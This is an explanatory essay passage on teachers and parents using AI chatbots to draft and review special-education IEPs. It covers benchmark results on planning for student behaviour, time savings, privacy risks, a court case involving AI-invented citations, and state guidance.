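Chen and Ou counted repeated text, which apparently wasn't done in the goal-writing trials. When their instructions to GPT-5.4 included an example of something a parent might say, the phrase turned up in more than 25 of 60 interviews, although they had asked for eight different types of parent. Automatic checks later reduced such phrases to below 10% of the final batch. These were imaginary interviews, not finished plans, but a teacher who pastes a sample goal into a chatbot's instructions could easily cause the same problem.

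The experts prepared their answers by correcting drafts from GPT-5.5. They left 64% of the fields unchanged and took less than three minutes per interview, compared with an estimated 30 minutes starting from a blank form. They had probably already read the interviews when scoring them, so the true time saving is smaller. The high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the experts didn't look hard for alternatives.

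### Planning for students with challenging behavior

Endrew's case largely concerned his behavior, and planning for behavior is harder than writing a reading goal because the same outburst can have many causes. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests whether models can respond to students who refuse work, withdraw, become distressed or clash with others. It used Gemini models to turn 300 published case studies into 923 short dialogues between a tutor and a student, each ending in a difficult moment. The model being tested had to write either the tutor's next reply or a plan for the following weeks.

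An answer succeeded if it matched at least one approach that had worked for the student in the original case study. Each case study had two or three such approaches on average.

| Model | Next reply | Plan for several weeks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 35.2% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 37.4% | 47.0% |
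| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0% | 19.0% | 31.7% |

All 11 models in the test did worse on longer plans, which are more like an IEP. The longer plans had slightly fewer approaches to match, but that difference is probably too small to explain the gap. The models were also better at choosing the right strategy from four options than at coming up with one. A teacher who already has some strategies in mind may therefore get more from a chatbot by asking it to compare them than by asking it to write a plan from scratch.

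The low scores partly reflect a strict test, which would count a good strategy as a failure if nobody had tried it with that student. The models also saw only a one-sentence description of the setting and six turns of dialogue, whereas a teacher could give a chatbot months of notes. The strongest public models of late 2026 weren't included and might do better. But the test shows that models often miss what helped a particular student when they have to infer the need from a short exchange.

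### What a teacher knows

Teachers who defend these tools mostly cite the time saved. A teacher with 35 plans who spends five hours on each needs 175 hours a year, so halving the work would free almost 88 hours. Celeste told Edutopia that AI lets her focus on building relationships with her students. Andrea Harkins-Brown of Johns Hopkins University argues that if AI handles the procedural parts of an IEP, the team can spend more time checking that the plan reflects the child's needs.

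This is a good argument if schools let teachers keep the time they save. Special education teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management, according to research by Elizabeth Bettini that Blad describes. Teachers would probably use some of the saved hours to work less in the evenings, which is also a benefit and might keep more of them in the job. But a district could respond by giving each teacher more students. The goal-writing trials didn't measure whether students received more teaching or made more progress.

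The main objection is that a chatbot has only the information someone has typed. David Bateman makes the point in the title of his article for the Council for Exceptional Children, *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child*. Capone, a special educator interviewed in the Council's *How AI Can Empower Not Replace Educators*, similarly says, "AI doesn't know the student." According to the review published by NASET, much of a teacher's knowledge comes from observing the child and talking with the family, and is hard to put into words.

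In *AI and the IEP*, a podcast episode about the article, Bateman also discusses how AI could help teachers write more individualized plans, provided it supports their professional judgment instead of replacing it. This is consistent with Bateman's reservations if the teacher supplies the knowledge and the chatbot helps to organize it. Celeste, for instance, gives ChatGPT the student's reading level, recent test results, interests and frustrations before asking for a draft.

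However, the details that make a draft more individual also make it more sensitive. Celeste leaves out names and other identifying information, but a rare diagnosis combined with a few habits may still identify a child in a small school. District agreements with software companies or a model that runs inside the school can reduce this risk. Without such protection, a careful teacher may have to give the chatbot a vaguer description and accept a more generic draft.

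The time savings also depend on how much the teacher revises. Saving three hours of typing and formatting doesn't hurt the child, but if the teacher saves that time by not thinking about the child, the plan will probably be worse even if it reads better. Coleman and Waterfield recommend that teachers check every draft against the student's data, tell parents which parts AI wrote, and keep a record of their edits. Researchers could also use that record to see how much individualization the teacher had to add.

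### Parents with chatbots

Parents have started to use the same tools on the documents schools send them. In *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?*, Stone describes parents who ask AI to explain an IEP's terminology or help them prepare for a meeting. Some parents of preschoolers used AI to turn a school goal into a matching goal for home.

Chatbots could reduce the advantage of families who can afford advice. A parent could ask one to compare this year's goals with last year's and list those that have hardly changed, the pattern Endrew's parents noticed, then check the list against both documents. Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process* suggests that AI can help parents understand their rights and state their concerns clearly, but warns that the resulting letter may not sound as if it is about a specific child. Parents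 and teachers therefore both risk bringing generic documents to the meeting.

Complaints about special education are rising, and some educators suspect that AI is helping more families file them. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, notes that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. If the suspicion is right, the increase may include both weak complaints and good ones that families previously could not have written. In July 2026, a federally funded center on special education disputes published a guide to help parents use AI in disagreements with schools.

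*Wilkes v. Canyons School*, a federal case in Utah that Zirkel describes for NASET, shows the danger of relying on AI. The parents of an autistic boy said that the district had failed him since third grade. To bring claims from more than two years earlier, they cited court decisions that AI had invented. In May 2026, the judge ruled for the district on those claims and ordered the parents' attorney to pay it $7,000. A parent without an attorney could make the same mistake and would have more trouble catching it.

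### Rules for AI-written plans

Zirkel presents *Wilkes* as AI's first appearance in special education litigation, but it concerned legal research, not a chatbot-drafted plan. Courts would probably judge such a plan by the existing standard, which requires the school to be able to explain how it suits the child. A teacher who can't say why a goal was included would have trouble giving that explanation, whoever wrote the goal. A finished AI draft could also become evidence of predetermination if the team refused to change it after hearing from the parents.

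Official guidance is sparse and inconsistent. Georgia's January 2025 guidance tells educators not to use AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs, partly because a parent might see an AI-written goal as disconnected from their child. According to a newsletter from ClassCloud, an education technology company, New York City's schools have banned using AI to develop IEPs, and no state has passed a binding law specifically on this. Most state guidance on AI in schools concerns students' use, not teachers'.

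Parents may be more open to AI than these bans suggest. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 64% of 336 parents whose child had an IEP or 504 plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in developing the plan. Some may have been comparing AI-assisted plans with the boilerplate they already receive. A ban would prevent a chatbot from inventing a child's sensory problems, but it would leave the drop-down menus in place. A rule requiring teachers to link each goal to a test result, an observation or something the family said would apply to goals from both chatbots and menus.
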